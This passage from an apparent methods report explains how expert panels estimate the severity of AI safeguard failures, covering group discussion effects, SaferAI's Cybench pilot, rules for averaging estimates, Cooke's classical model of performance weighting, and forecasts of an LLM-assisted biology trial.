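In both trials, everyone who gave a second estimate could take part in the discussion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from thinking about the question twice, and without a control group there is no way to tell how much. Both trials also used questions from fields with plenty of data, and the answers either already existed or arrived within months. A panel rating the invented finding would have neither advantage, so it may improve less than the modest amount seen in these trials.

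### Groupthink and social influence

*Groupthink* occurs when a group converges on one view because of social pressure rather than evidence. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes it as putting the group's cohesion ahead of accuracy, which can lead to overconfident decisions. The usual examples are the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

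Groups can also go wrong when their members aren't trying to preserve harmony. Members may follow whoever is most dogmatic, leave the work to others, or discuss what they all already know while one of them doesn't mention an important fact. Failing to share facts is especially harmful on a panel whose members were chosen for their different kinds of knowledge.

Experts' ratings can converge because of groupthink, but they also converge when the experts learn a decisive fact. A reader who sees only the final range can't tell which happened, and a narrow range looks equally reassuring either way.

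#### When influence narrows the range and nothing else

Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found in experiments that when people saw others' estimates, their own estimates converged but the group did not become more accurate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, cite this result as evidence that even weak social influence can make a crowd's average less accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains how this happens when a crowd starts out biased. People shift towards the most common values, which are wrong, and the estimates cluster more tightly around them, so the group appears to agree on a value that may be far from the truth.

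For example, suppose the right answer is 20 and five people say 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Each of them sees the average of 10 and moves halfway towards it, so the new answers are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The range has halved, but the average is still 10, and the highest answer has dropped from 14 to 12, further from the right answer.

#### When debate helped

Navajas and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. The audience then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute to agree on an answer to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again. The researchers based their main comparison on the 280 groups with complete answers.

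On average, individuals' errors fell by 31% after the debates. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. On the questions that nobody discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of the averages by less than 3%, so the gain came from discussion rather than from answering twice. The IDEA trials did not include this comparison.

In the study by Navajas and colleagues, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together, as in the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, but moved the groups' averages further apart. Each group had followed its own line of argument, so the groups made different mistakes, which partly cancelled when the researchers averaged several groups. For the same reason, averaging the answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the answers of the same number of people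 who had talked to each other.

One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The advantage of discussion appeared only with three or more groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that one-minute discussions in small groups improve collective accuracy, but doesn't mention this condition. The condition is crucial for severity panels because most of them are a single group.

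#### What differed

Navajas and colleagues point to the exchange of reasons. In many of the earlier experiments, people saw others' answers but could not discuss them, so they could only move towards a number. When Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average as a description of how they had reached agreement, and rated simple averaging much lower. These ratings are self-reports, but they fit Rowe and Wright's result that seeing others' reasons improves forecasts more than seeing their average does.

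The effect of discussion also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. On questions where most first estimates were low and a few were extremely high, groups tended to become more accurate when some members had more influence than others, as happens in an open discussion. Equal influence worked better on questions where the first estimates were spread evenly around the middle.

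Their explanation is that a few enormous guesses can badly skew a plain average. A randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of those guesses, so following the leader pulls the group's estimate back toward the more typical ones. This is fairly reliable with 50 people, but with five there is a one in five chance that the most persuasive member also made the most extreme guess.

The number of attackers and the damage per attack have no upper limit near the typical guess, so discussion may help more on those questions than on the chance of extra damage. An organiser could also limit the effect of an enormous guess by using the median, which, unlike discussion, doesn't depend on anyone being persuasive.

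### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI ran a small IDEA workshop before its nine-model study. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes every participant's first and second estimates, so readers can follow a discussion about AI risk almost person by person.

In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a very large company with deceptive emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in creating malware. The organisers asked them to assume that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to an AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%, and the organisers gave the experts that figure as a starting value.

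The organisers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles that SaferAI also used later. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts re-estimated the chance of success, assuming it was the hardest one the AI could solve.

Twenty people were invited and 11 accepted, but two of those 11 could not attend and two left halfway through. The remaining seven worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. The workshop was online and lasted two hours. Each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

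#### The fourth task

The fourth task, breaking out of a restricted programming environment, had taken the fastest team just over four hours. The published estimates at this point cover five people, three in Group A and two in Group B.

| Expert | Group | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

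In Group A, the spread between the highest and lowest estimates fell from 20 percentage points to 5, and the average rose from 51.7% to 58.3%. In Group B, both people settled on 33%, and the average barely moved. The gap between the two averages grew from about 18 points to 25.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, whereas real malware involves many connected ones. They also thought that few people know how to use an AI model well for this work. Expert 5 could not have solved the task in four hours, but noted that building tools around an AI model is still hard.

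Compared with the 25% starting value, Group A's answer means that the AI adds 33 percentage points to the attackers' chance of success, and Group B's means that it adds 8. An organiser who had convened only Group A would have reported four times as much uplift as one who had convened only Group B, and either panel would have been in close agreement. The average of all five experts' answers is 48%, which is not close to any individual answer.

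#### How typical the fourth task was

The following table gives the same calculation for all five tasks, using the five people with complete figures:

| Task, with fastest human time | Gap between group averages, before and after discussion | Spread within Group A, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 minutes) | 5.4 and 2.5 points | 8 and 0 points |
| 2 (42 minutes) | 15.5 and 14.2 | 20 and 10 |
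| 3 (about 2 hours) | 10 and 9 | 20 and 13 |
| 4 (about 4 hours) | 18.2 and 25.3 | 20 and 5 |
| 5 (5½ hours) | 32.5 and 33.7 | 10 and 5 |

Group A's ratings converged in every discussion. Discussion brought the groups slightly closer together on the first three tasks and moved them clearly apart only once. In that case the gap widened by 7 points, 5 of which came from Expert 3's 15-point rise.

Discussion may still have driven the groups apart. By the fourth task, each group had already talked three times, so its "first" estimates were no longer independent. Expert 5 commented on the last task that, based on the discussion, they should think more about whether the puzzle resembles a real network and less about whether it is hard. This suggests how earlier conversations carried over. But the groups may also have held different views from the start that only the harder tasks revealed. The pilot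 had only five people and no group that worked without discussion, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The true probabilities are also unknown, so either group could be right.

#### Misreadings and upward bias

Murray and colleagues left two experts out of their analysis because conversations after the workshop confirmed that the two had misread the question. On the first task, one participant's estimate fell from 75% to 30%, with no written reason for either figure. Others asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Participants answered with slightly different assumptions, and five minutes of discussion was evidently too short to resolve these differences, even though doing so is a main purpose of discussion in IDEA.

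Some participants also reported an upward bias. Because the tasks came in order of increasing difficulty, they felt inclined to raise the probability each time. Part of the rise makes sense, since an AI that can solve harder puzzles is more capable. At least one expert lowered their estimate, from 45% after the second task to 40% on the third, which seemed more tedious than difficult. But an organiser can't tell from the final figures how much of the rise came from the order. Giving half the experts the tasks in reverse order would provide a rough check.

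The starting value may have pulled estimates in the other direction by anchoring people to 25%. The two members of Group B never went above 38%, which could be due to anchoring or could follow from their argument about tidy puzzles.

The published record includes reasons for many of the first estimates but has no separate column for why experts changed them. Expert 3 may have learned something important about the fourth task, or may have deferred to two colleagues with higher figures. A one-sentence explanation of the change would have been more useful than a more precise estimate.

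### Running the meeting for the invented finding

The organiser of the invented panel has half a day in the fourth week. She keeps every first estimate in a file that the experts can't change, so the reviewer can later see how the discussion changed the estimates. She splits the panel into two groups that talk separately. The specialists in attacks, AI systems and forecasting form one, and the incident responder and the loss specialist form the other. Groups of three and two are too small for the statistical advantage that Navajas and colleagues found, but they can reveal a split like the one in SaferAI's pilot. For a finding that might be critical, a developer could pay for two full groups.

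Each group has half an hour to discuss each of the three questions, six times as long as in the pilot. The facilitator begins with the experts' reasons, leaves the average until later, and asks each person for one relevant fact that the others may not know. In the nuclear guideline by Boring and colleagues, by contrast, the analyst reads out the average before the experts discuss it.

Suppose the first estimates of how many attackers found the gap are 7, 40 and 3 in the larger group, and 4 and 2 in the smaller one. The AI specialist, who said 40, explains that he counted every account that got an answer. The forecaster points out that the question excludes students and security researchers. The specialist changes his estimate to 6 and gives his reason as "misread the question". The panel's median stays at 4, but its average falls from 11.2 to 4.4. A report with only the medians would leave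 out this correction, which was the most useful result of the meeting.

After the separate discussions, everyone gives a second private estimate. The groups then meet for an hour, hear each other's reasons and estimate a final time. If one group only lacked a fact, the gap between their estimates should shrink. If the groups still disagree, the organiser reports both views and the assumption that divides them, because an average could hide that the groups place the finding in different severity bands.

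Anyone who changes a number writes a one-sentence reason. The reviewer can examine a reason like "I hadn't thought of people reselling access." "Moved closer to the others" is a warning sign, and several such notes would justify giving more attention to the first estimates. Some reasons fall in between. For example, the forecaster might raise her estimate of the damage per success from $2 million to $5 million and write that the loss specialist knows more about this. That may well be sensible, but the panel then has only one informed opinion about the damage, even though it seems to have two.

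## Combining the estimates and weighting experts by past accuracy

After the last round of private estimates, the organiser of the invented panel must combine five answers to each question into one. The simplest rule is to give every expert the same weight and take the average, but different kinds of average can give very different results when the probabilities are small.

### Which average to take

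Suppose two experts put the probability of an event at 1% and 0.01%. The arithmetic mean of their answers, half the sum, is about 0.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is close to half the higher answer and would hardly change if the second expert had said 0.001%. The geometric mean lies halfway between the two answers on a scale of powers of ten, so both experts affect it equally.

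The arithmetic mean is the natural choice for estimating expected harm. If one expert estimates an event's probability at 100 in 10,000, another estimates it at 1 in 10,000, and each is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 50.5 in 10,000. The geometric mean better reflects what a typical expert thinks, and one extreme answer moves it less, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

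In the invented finding, suppose the final estimates of the chance of extra damage are again 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.3%, and the geometric mean is about 2%, close to the median. With four attackers and $5 million of damage per success, the added harm is $660,000 using the arithmetic mean and about $395,000 using the geometric mean, a difference due entirely to the organiser's choice of formula.

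### Averaging ranges

The experts also give 5% and 95% quantiles. Averaging the experts' 5% values, medians, and 95% values separately can produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Its width is always the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their ranges are, so it doesn't reflect that disagreement.

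The alternative is a *linear pool*, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. In this example, the pool spreads its probability over both ranges. SaferAI's simulation produced a linear pool by picking one expert at random in each run.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared averaging quantiles with the equal-weight linear pool on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In each study, experts had also answered questions whose true answers the analysts knew or later learned. Averaging quantiles gave ranges so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected them in 18 of the studies. The same test rejected the equal-weight linear pool in only one.

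A linear pool can also give a better single estimate than averaging the experts' medians. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200.

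Across 570 such estimates, the error of the average of the medians was typically 1.46 times that of the median of the equal-weight pool. The pool's error was therefore about 32% smaller, not 46% smaller as Cooke and colleagues report.

### The pipe-break study

The averaging rule can matter a lot, as the NRC found when it asked a panel to estimate how often pipes and other components in a reactor's cooling system would break. The agency was considering whether emergency cooling systems still had to be designed for a break in the largest pipe. Such breaks are too rare to estimate their frequency from records alone, so the panel combined operating experience with calculations of how cracks grow. Each member estimated frequencies for six sizes of break and three time periods.

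In the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), the panellists mostly agreed about what causes breaks, but their numerical estimates varied much more. The analysts then tested how the group's result changed with the shape of the distributions, the correlations between answers, a correction for overconfidence and the method of averaging, and found that the method of averaging mattered most.

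The analysts used the geometric mean for their main results. It was close to the panel's median, as it is for the five answers in the invented finding, and generally agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates. The arithmetic mean and the linear pool gave significantly higher means and 95% quantiles.

Agreement with past experience gives the geometric mean some support, but less for the largest breaks, which are the rarest. The NRC did not recommend one set of frequencies for every use. When its staff chose a break size for the proposed rule, they considered the results of all the sensitivity studies together. An organiser rating a safeguard failure could similarly name one rule for combining the estimates in advance and also publish the results under the others. If she waited until she had seen the experts' answers, she could pick whichever rule gave the rating she wanted.

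### One expert in the earthquake dispute

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order but gave different absolute hazards. The resulting dispute led to the SSHAC procedures.

One member of Livermore's panel, whom the documents call AE5, supplied a model of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, Livermore had acknowledged that his input could dominate the upper quantiles of the hazard, especially at sites on rock. Critics questioned how he had developed a model for the eastern states from western data. The same review suspected that the industry study had the opposite fault and understated the uncertainty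 about shaking.

An estimate that dominates the upper quantiles can easily dominate the mean too. Suppose four experts put the yearly frequency of dangerous shaking at 1 in a million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 21 in a million, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it, even though all five have equal weight. In the invented finding, the expert who said 10% accounts for 61% of the 3.3% average. Without that answer, the average would be 1.6%.

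The fifth expert may still be right, and if he is the only one who has noticed a real danger, a rule that reduces his influence makes the estimate worse. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, 1997) concluded that the differences between hazard studies came from procedure rather than technical disagreements, and recommended better ways of questioning experts and integrating their views. Another approach is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well.

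### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind in the late 1980s. In his *classical model*, experts answer the study's main questions and also seed questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions and uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the main questions.

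According to Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the best seed questions are on the same subject as the study and concern figures that will be published shortly after the elicitation. For example, experts questioned in November could predict the figures in an official report on childhood vaccination due in December. When there are no data on the subject, the analyst has to use a closely related one. For a study of a parasite that had only just reached a species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the species being studied.

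Seed questions should make experts reason under uncertainty, not just recall facts. They should have the same format as the main questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. If experts could look up the answers, they should work with the facilitator present, in person or by video.

#### The calibration score

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. The analyst counts the actual shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄, over *M* seed questions and calculates

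*r* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds nothing. If the shares match exactly, *r* is zero, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a standard curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

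Suppose Expert A answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across her four intervals. Then

*r* = 20 × (0.069 − 0.047 − 0.047 + 0.069) ≈ 0.89

and her score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, since half a true answer can't fall in each outer interval. An expert with five true answers in each of the middle intervals and none outside would score only 0.55. Her ranges may be too wide, because a 90% range should miss about one answer in ten.

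For Expert C, the true answers fall 4, 2, 1 and 3 across the four intervals, giving an *r* of about 21.1 and a calibration score of about 0.0001. Seven of the ten answers lie outside his 90% ranges. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the answer, seven or more misses would happen about once in 110,000 such tests. The calibration score differs from this probability because it depends on the counts in all four intervals and because the chi-square curve is only an approximation.

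#### The information score

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The second score therefore measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if there is one, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of this range that the expert's four intervals take up. Then

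information = 0.05 ln(0.05/*a*) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*b*) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*c*) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*d*)

The score is zero if the expert spreads her probability evenly over the whole range. On a question about a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give a score of 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 are half as far apart and give roughly double the score, 1.15.

However, the score does not always follow the width. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75. Her range is three times as wide, but she also scores 1.15 because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

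An expert's score for a question also depends on the other experts' answers. If one of them gives an extreme answer, the overall range widens and everyone else looks more informative. When answers differ by several powers of ten, analysts use a logarithmic scale.

#### Weights and cut-off

For each expert, the analyst averages the information score over the seed questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get a weight of zero. The analyst divides each remaining expert's product by the sum of the remaining experts' products to get that expert's weight.

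The table adds an Expert B, whose true answers fall 1, 6, 2 and 1. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 58% |
| B | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 42% |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.00016 | 0.01% |

Expert C's ranges are about half as wide as A's, but this doesn't make up for his poor calibration. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the scoring deliberately prevents experts from offsetting poor calibration by sounding certain. Information scores in a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten.

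With the cut-off and enough seed questions, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so analysts may set it at 0.05 or 0.01, or low enough to include everyone. They may also try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the pooled estimates the best score on the seed questions. This "optimised" version often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

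#### The pooled distribution

The pooled probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. In the invented panel, experts A, B and C have medians of 1%, 3% and 10% for the chance of extra damage. Suppose A's 95% quantile and C's 5% quantile are both 3%. A therefore gives a 5% probability that the true figure is above 3%, B gives 50%, and C gives 95%.

With equal weights for these three, the pooled probability is 50%. With the weights in the table, it is 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 50%, or about 24%. If an optimised cut-off left only A, the pooled probability would be 5%. In a simulation like SaferAI's, the computer would pick A in 58% of the runs and B in nearly all the others.

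A variant called item weights uses an expert's information score on each question instead of her average across all questions. An expert who knows little about a topic can then lower her weight on that question by giving a wide range. This would suit a panel with mixed expertise, provided its members recognize which topics they know little about.

#### How much ten questions can tell

With ten seed questions, each of a well-calibrated expert's outer intervals should contain only 0.5 true answers on average. Cooke says so few questions can reveal only large differences between experts. If one true answer had fallen below expert A's 5% quantile instead of just above her median, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

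Hanea and Nane show that such a difference can mean little. They construct two experts who score 0.83 and 0.39, the same as A and B. The two give identical answers except for four medians, and the lower-scoring expert's four medians are exactly right. He loses points because the method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any calibration score above about 0.05 as good, and they recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more. By the 0.05 standard, there is good reason to reduce C's weight but little reason to prefer A to B.

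### How well performance weights have worked

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Even the best expert scored below 0.05 in seven of those studies.

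Equal-weight pools did much better than the individual experts in them because the pools keep the experts' disagreement, which makes their ranges wider. The pools scored below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. Passing a test with about ten questions is weak evidence, but the individual experts faced the same questions and mostly failed.

Performance weights did even better on the seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke scored each method by the product of calibration and information, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of more than three. Using only the best expert also beat equal weights, typically by a factor of 1.84. In Cooke's later count, which covers studies up to 2021, performance weights beat equal weights in 53 of 58.

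The exceptions include a study of political violence with 16 experts and 21 seed questions, in which equal weights scored twice as high as performance weights. In a study of geopolitics, performance weights scored more than four times as high as equal weights. These two studies had opposite results, and their subjects are among the closest on the list to AI misuse because both depend on what people decide to do.

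#### Testing on questions left out

Testing weights on the same questions used to choose them makes the weights look better than they are, because an expert's lucky answers both raise that expert's weight and improve the test result. The study's main questions would provide the best test, but their answers rarely become known, so analysts split the seed questions instead. With ten seed questions, they calculate weights from eight, test the combined estimates on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs.

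On this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, the chance of so many wins would be about 1 in 1,000. In the larger collection, performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies. The typical advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.4 in the 33 studies and 1.6 in the larger collection.

In the 49 studies, performance weights had a lower average calibration score on held-out questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). They still scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower.

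Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and both pools are close to that. Their view is reasonable when a decision requires a precise number. But a severity rating can depend on the upper end of the range, so a developer might prefer a wider range with slightly better calibration.

Performance weights did better than equal weights on average, but not in every study. In a study labelled San Diego, they looked better on all ten seed questions together but did worse on questions left out of the weighting, however the analysts divided them. Colson and Cooke suggest using equal weights in such a case. Across studies, the advantage of performance weights was largest when the best expert was well calibrated, and it had little to do with the number of experts or seed questions.

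Weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and the analysts calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them went from no weight in some sets to all of the weight in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

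#### Are differences between experts just chance?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are really better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly redistributed each panel's answers among its experts, separately for each seed question, so that each "scrambled expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per study.

If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. For example, the real panel's average calibration score should be in the top 5% of the scrambled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. Across all the studies, the probability of such a large departure from chance would be about three in a trillion if experts didn't differ. Still, the differences could be due to chance in about a fifth of the panels, and an organiser can't be sure that her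 panel isn't one of them.

The test shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others in the same session. This may not reflect lasting skill, because the test cannot distinguish a less skilled expert from one who did badly throughout because they were tired or distracted that afternoon. The test also does not directly measure accuracy on the main questions.

### Objections and replies

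In 2008 Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights had any advantage on questions other than those used to set them. As Colson and Cooke describe his analysis, he left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the combined estimate on the omitted question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses by other researchers applied the same approach to more studies, and only one found a significant advantage.

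Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. His example is a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. They do equally well over the ten tosses, so each gets half the weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%.

If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight. The analyst then tests the pool on the omitted tail, to which it gives a probability of only 32% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%). The same happens in reverse when the omitted toss is a head. Over all ten tosses, the results are about 100 times less likely under these pools than under the original pool, although the experts are the same.

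The example shows that the bias exists, but not how large it was in Clemen's 14 studies, because real experts are seldom such exact opposites. Leaving out two questions at a time doesn't entirely remove the bias. But the bias makes performance weights look worse, so it can't explain why they did better in the later tests.

In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a different objection, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. The shuffling test partly addresses this, since it showed consistent differences between experts, but it doesn't show that experts who score well on seed questions also answer the main ones well.

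Some evidence supports their worry. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The classical model relies on skill carrying over from the seed questions to the main questions, which is most plausible when the two sets are very similar. We do not know whether suitable seed questions exist for AI safeguard failures.

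Another complaint is that the method throws away experts' work. In an earlier ice sheet study, the optimised pool gave weight to only two people. Hanea and Nane reply that the weighted experts often have the same knowledge as an expert who gets no weight. Everyone's quantiles still help to set the overall range, and the report includes everyone's reasons. This reply may be less convincing for a mixed panel, where the person with no weight could be the only one who knows how criminals choose their tools.

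Much of the favourable evidence also comes from Cooke and his co-authors. They have published their data, so others can check the results, but Colson and Cooke report that several groups' programs gave different numbers for the same studies. They also report that the program they adopted had errors, since corrected, that affected a few cases. Until independent groups get the same results with checked software, the size of the advantage is less certain than the very small probabilities suggest.

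### Weights for the invented finding

For the invented panel, an equal-weight linear pool is the safer main result. The experts come from five fields, so a seed question about insurance claims would favour the loss specialist, and one about criminal forums would favour the attack specialist. Hanea and Nane advise balancing the seed questions when a study covers several fields. With three main questions, that could mean 15 seed questions, five for each, which at three minutes per question would add 45 minutes to each one-hour interview.

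Writing the questions would take longer than answering them. Cooke and colleagues say finding good questions requires close study of the subject, preferably with a specialist on the team. An organiser with six weeks would struggle to do this while also searching logs and writing the background sheet.

A standing pool of experts would make testing more practical. Members could answer seed questions when they join and a few new ones each year, so their scores would be ready before a finding needed rating and would be based on far more than ten answers. Spreading the questions over several sessions would also show whether the same people do well each time.

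Once the experts have accuracy scores, the organiser can calculate the result with equal weights and with performance weights, using a cut-off she fixed beforehand. If both give the same rating, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If they differ, she can find the expert responsible for the difference and read their reasons. An expert with very poor scores who estimates a 10% chance of extra damage may be overconfident, or may have described a route to that damage that the others can't rule out. In the second case, she should report the higher result next to the main one and explain why.

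## How accurate AI risk experts have been when outcomes became known

Nobody will ever learn how much harm most safeguard failures added, so a severity panel can seldom check its answers. But researchers have asked people who study AI risk to predict outcomes that later became known, such as test scores and the result of a laboratory trial. These cases give some idea of how far to trust a panel's numbers and whether an organiser could find seed questions for scoring its members.

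### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

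Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts, the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial, and the results. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
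| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Only five of the 76 people without models and four of the 77 with them completed the core tasks. If each person with a model had a 27% chance of success, about 21 would be expected to succeed, and four or fewer would succeed in about one in a million such trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer would succeed in only about 0.4% of trials. The 12% forecast for the group without models fits the result better, since five or fewer people would succeed in about 9% of trials at that rate.

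The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small. The institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the other experts, or between virologists and everyone else. When it repeatedly redrew the samples at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws.

Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but their planning assumptions were still further off than the median forecast. They report that assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected, while growing cells was easier than expected. More than half of the participants without AI models succeeded at growing cells.

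### Success rates and uplift

A severity rating depends on how much difference a failure made, so the ratio in the last column matters more than either success rate. The virologists look much better on that ratio than on the success rates. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, almost the same as the 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks, using a statistical model that pooled evidence from all the tasks. Virologists might therefore rank first if an organiser scored experts on relative uplift, though they would get little weight if scored on success rates. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical expert's own ratio, but it is a good reason to ask seed questions about differences when the main questions are about differences.

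The trial was also too small to settle how much the models helped. The observed ratio of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculated that with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The median forecasts imply odds about 2.7 times as high, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. The trial is strong evidence that the forecasters expected too many successes, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much the models would raise the odds of success.

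People with models did make more progress. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell task about six days sooner. A question about completing everything within eight weeks does not measure this kind of help, and an attacker may have more time.

The trial comes close to testing a classifier outage, because the models ran without classifiers. But its comparison group had no AI models. To measure what an outage adds, the researchers would have needed a third group using the same models with the classifiers on.

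### How little the risk estimates moved

The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked the 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later it told them the trial's results, and 65 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

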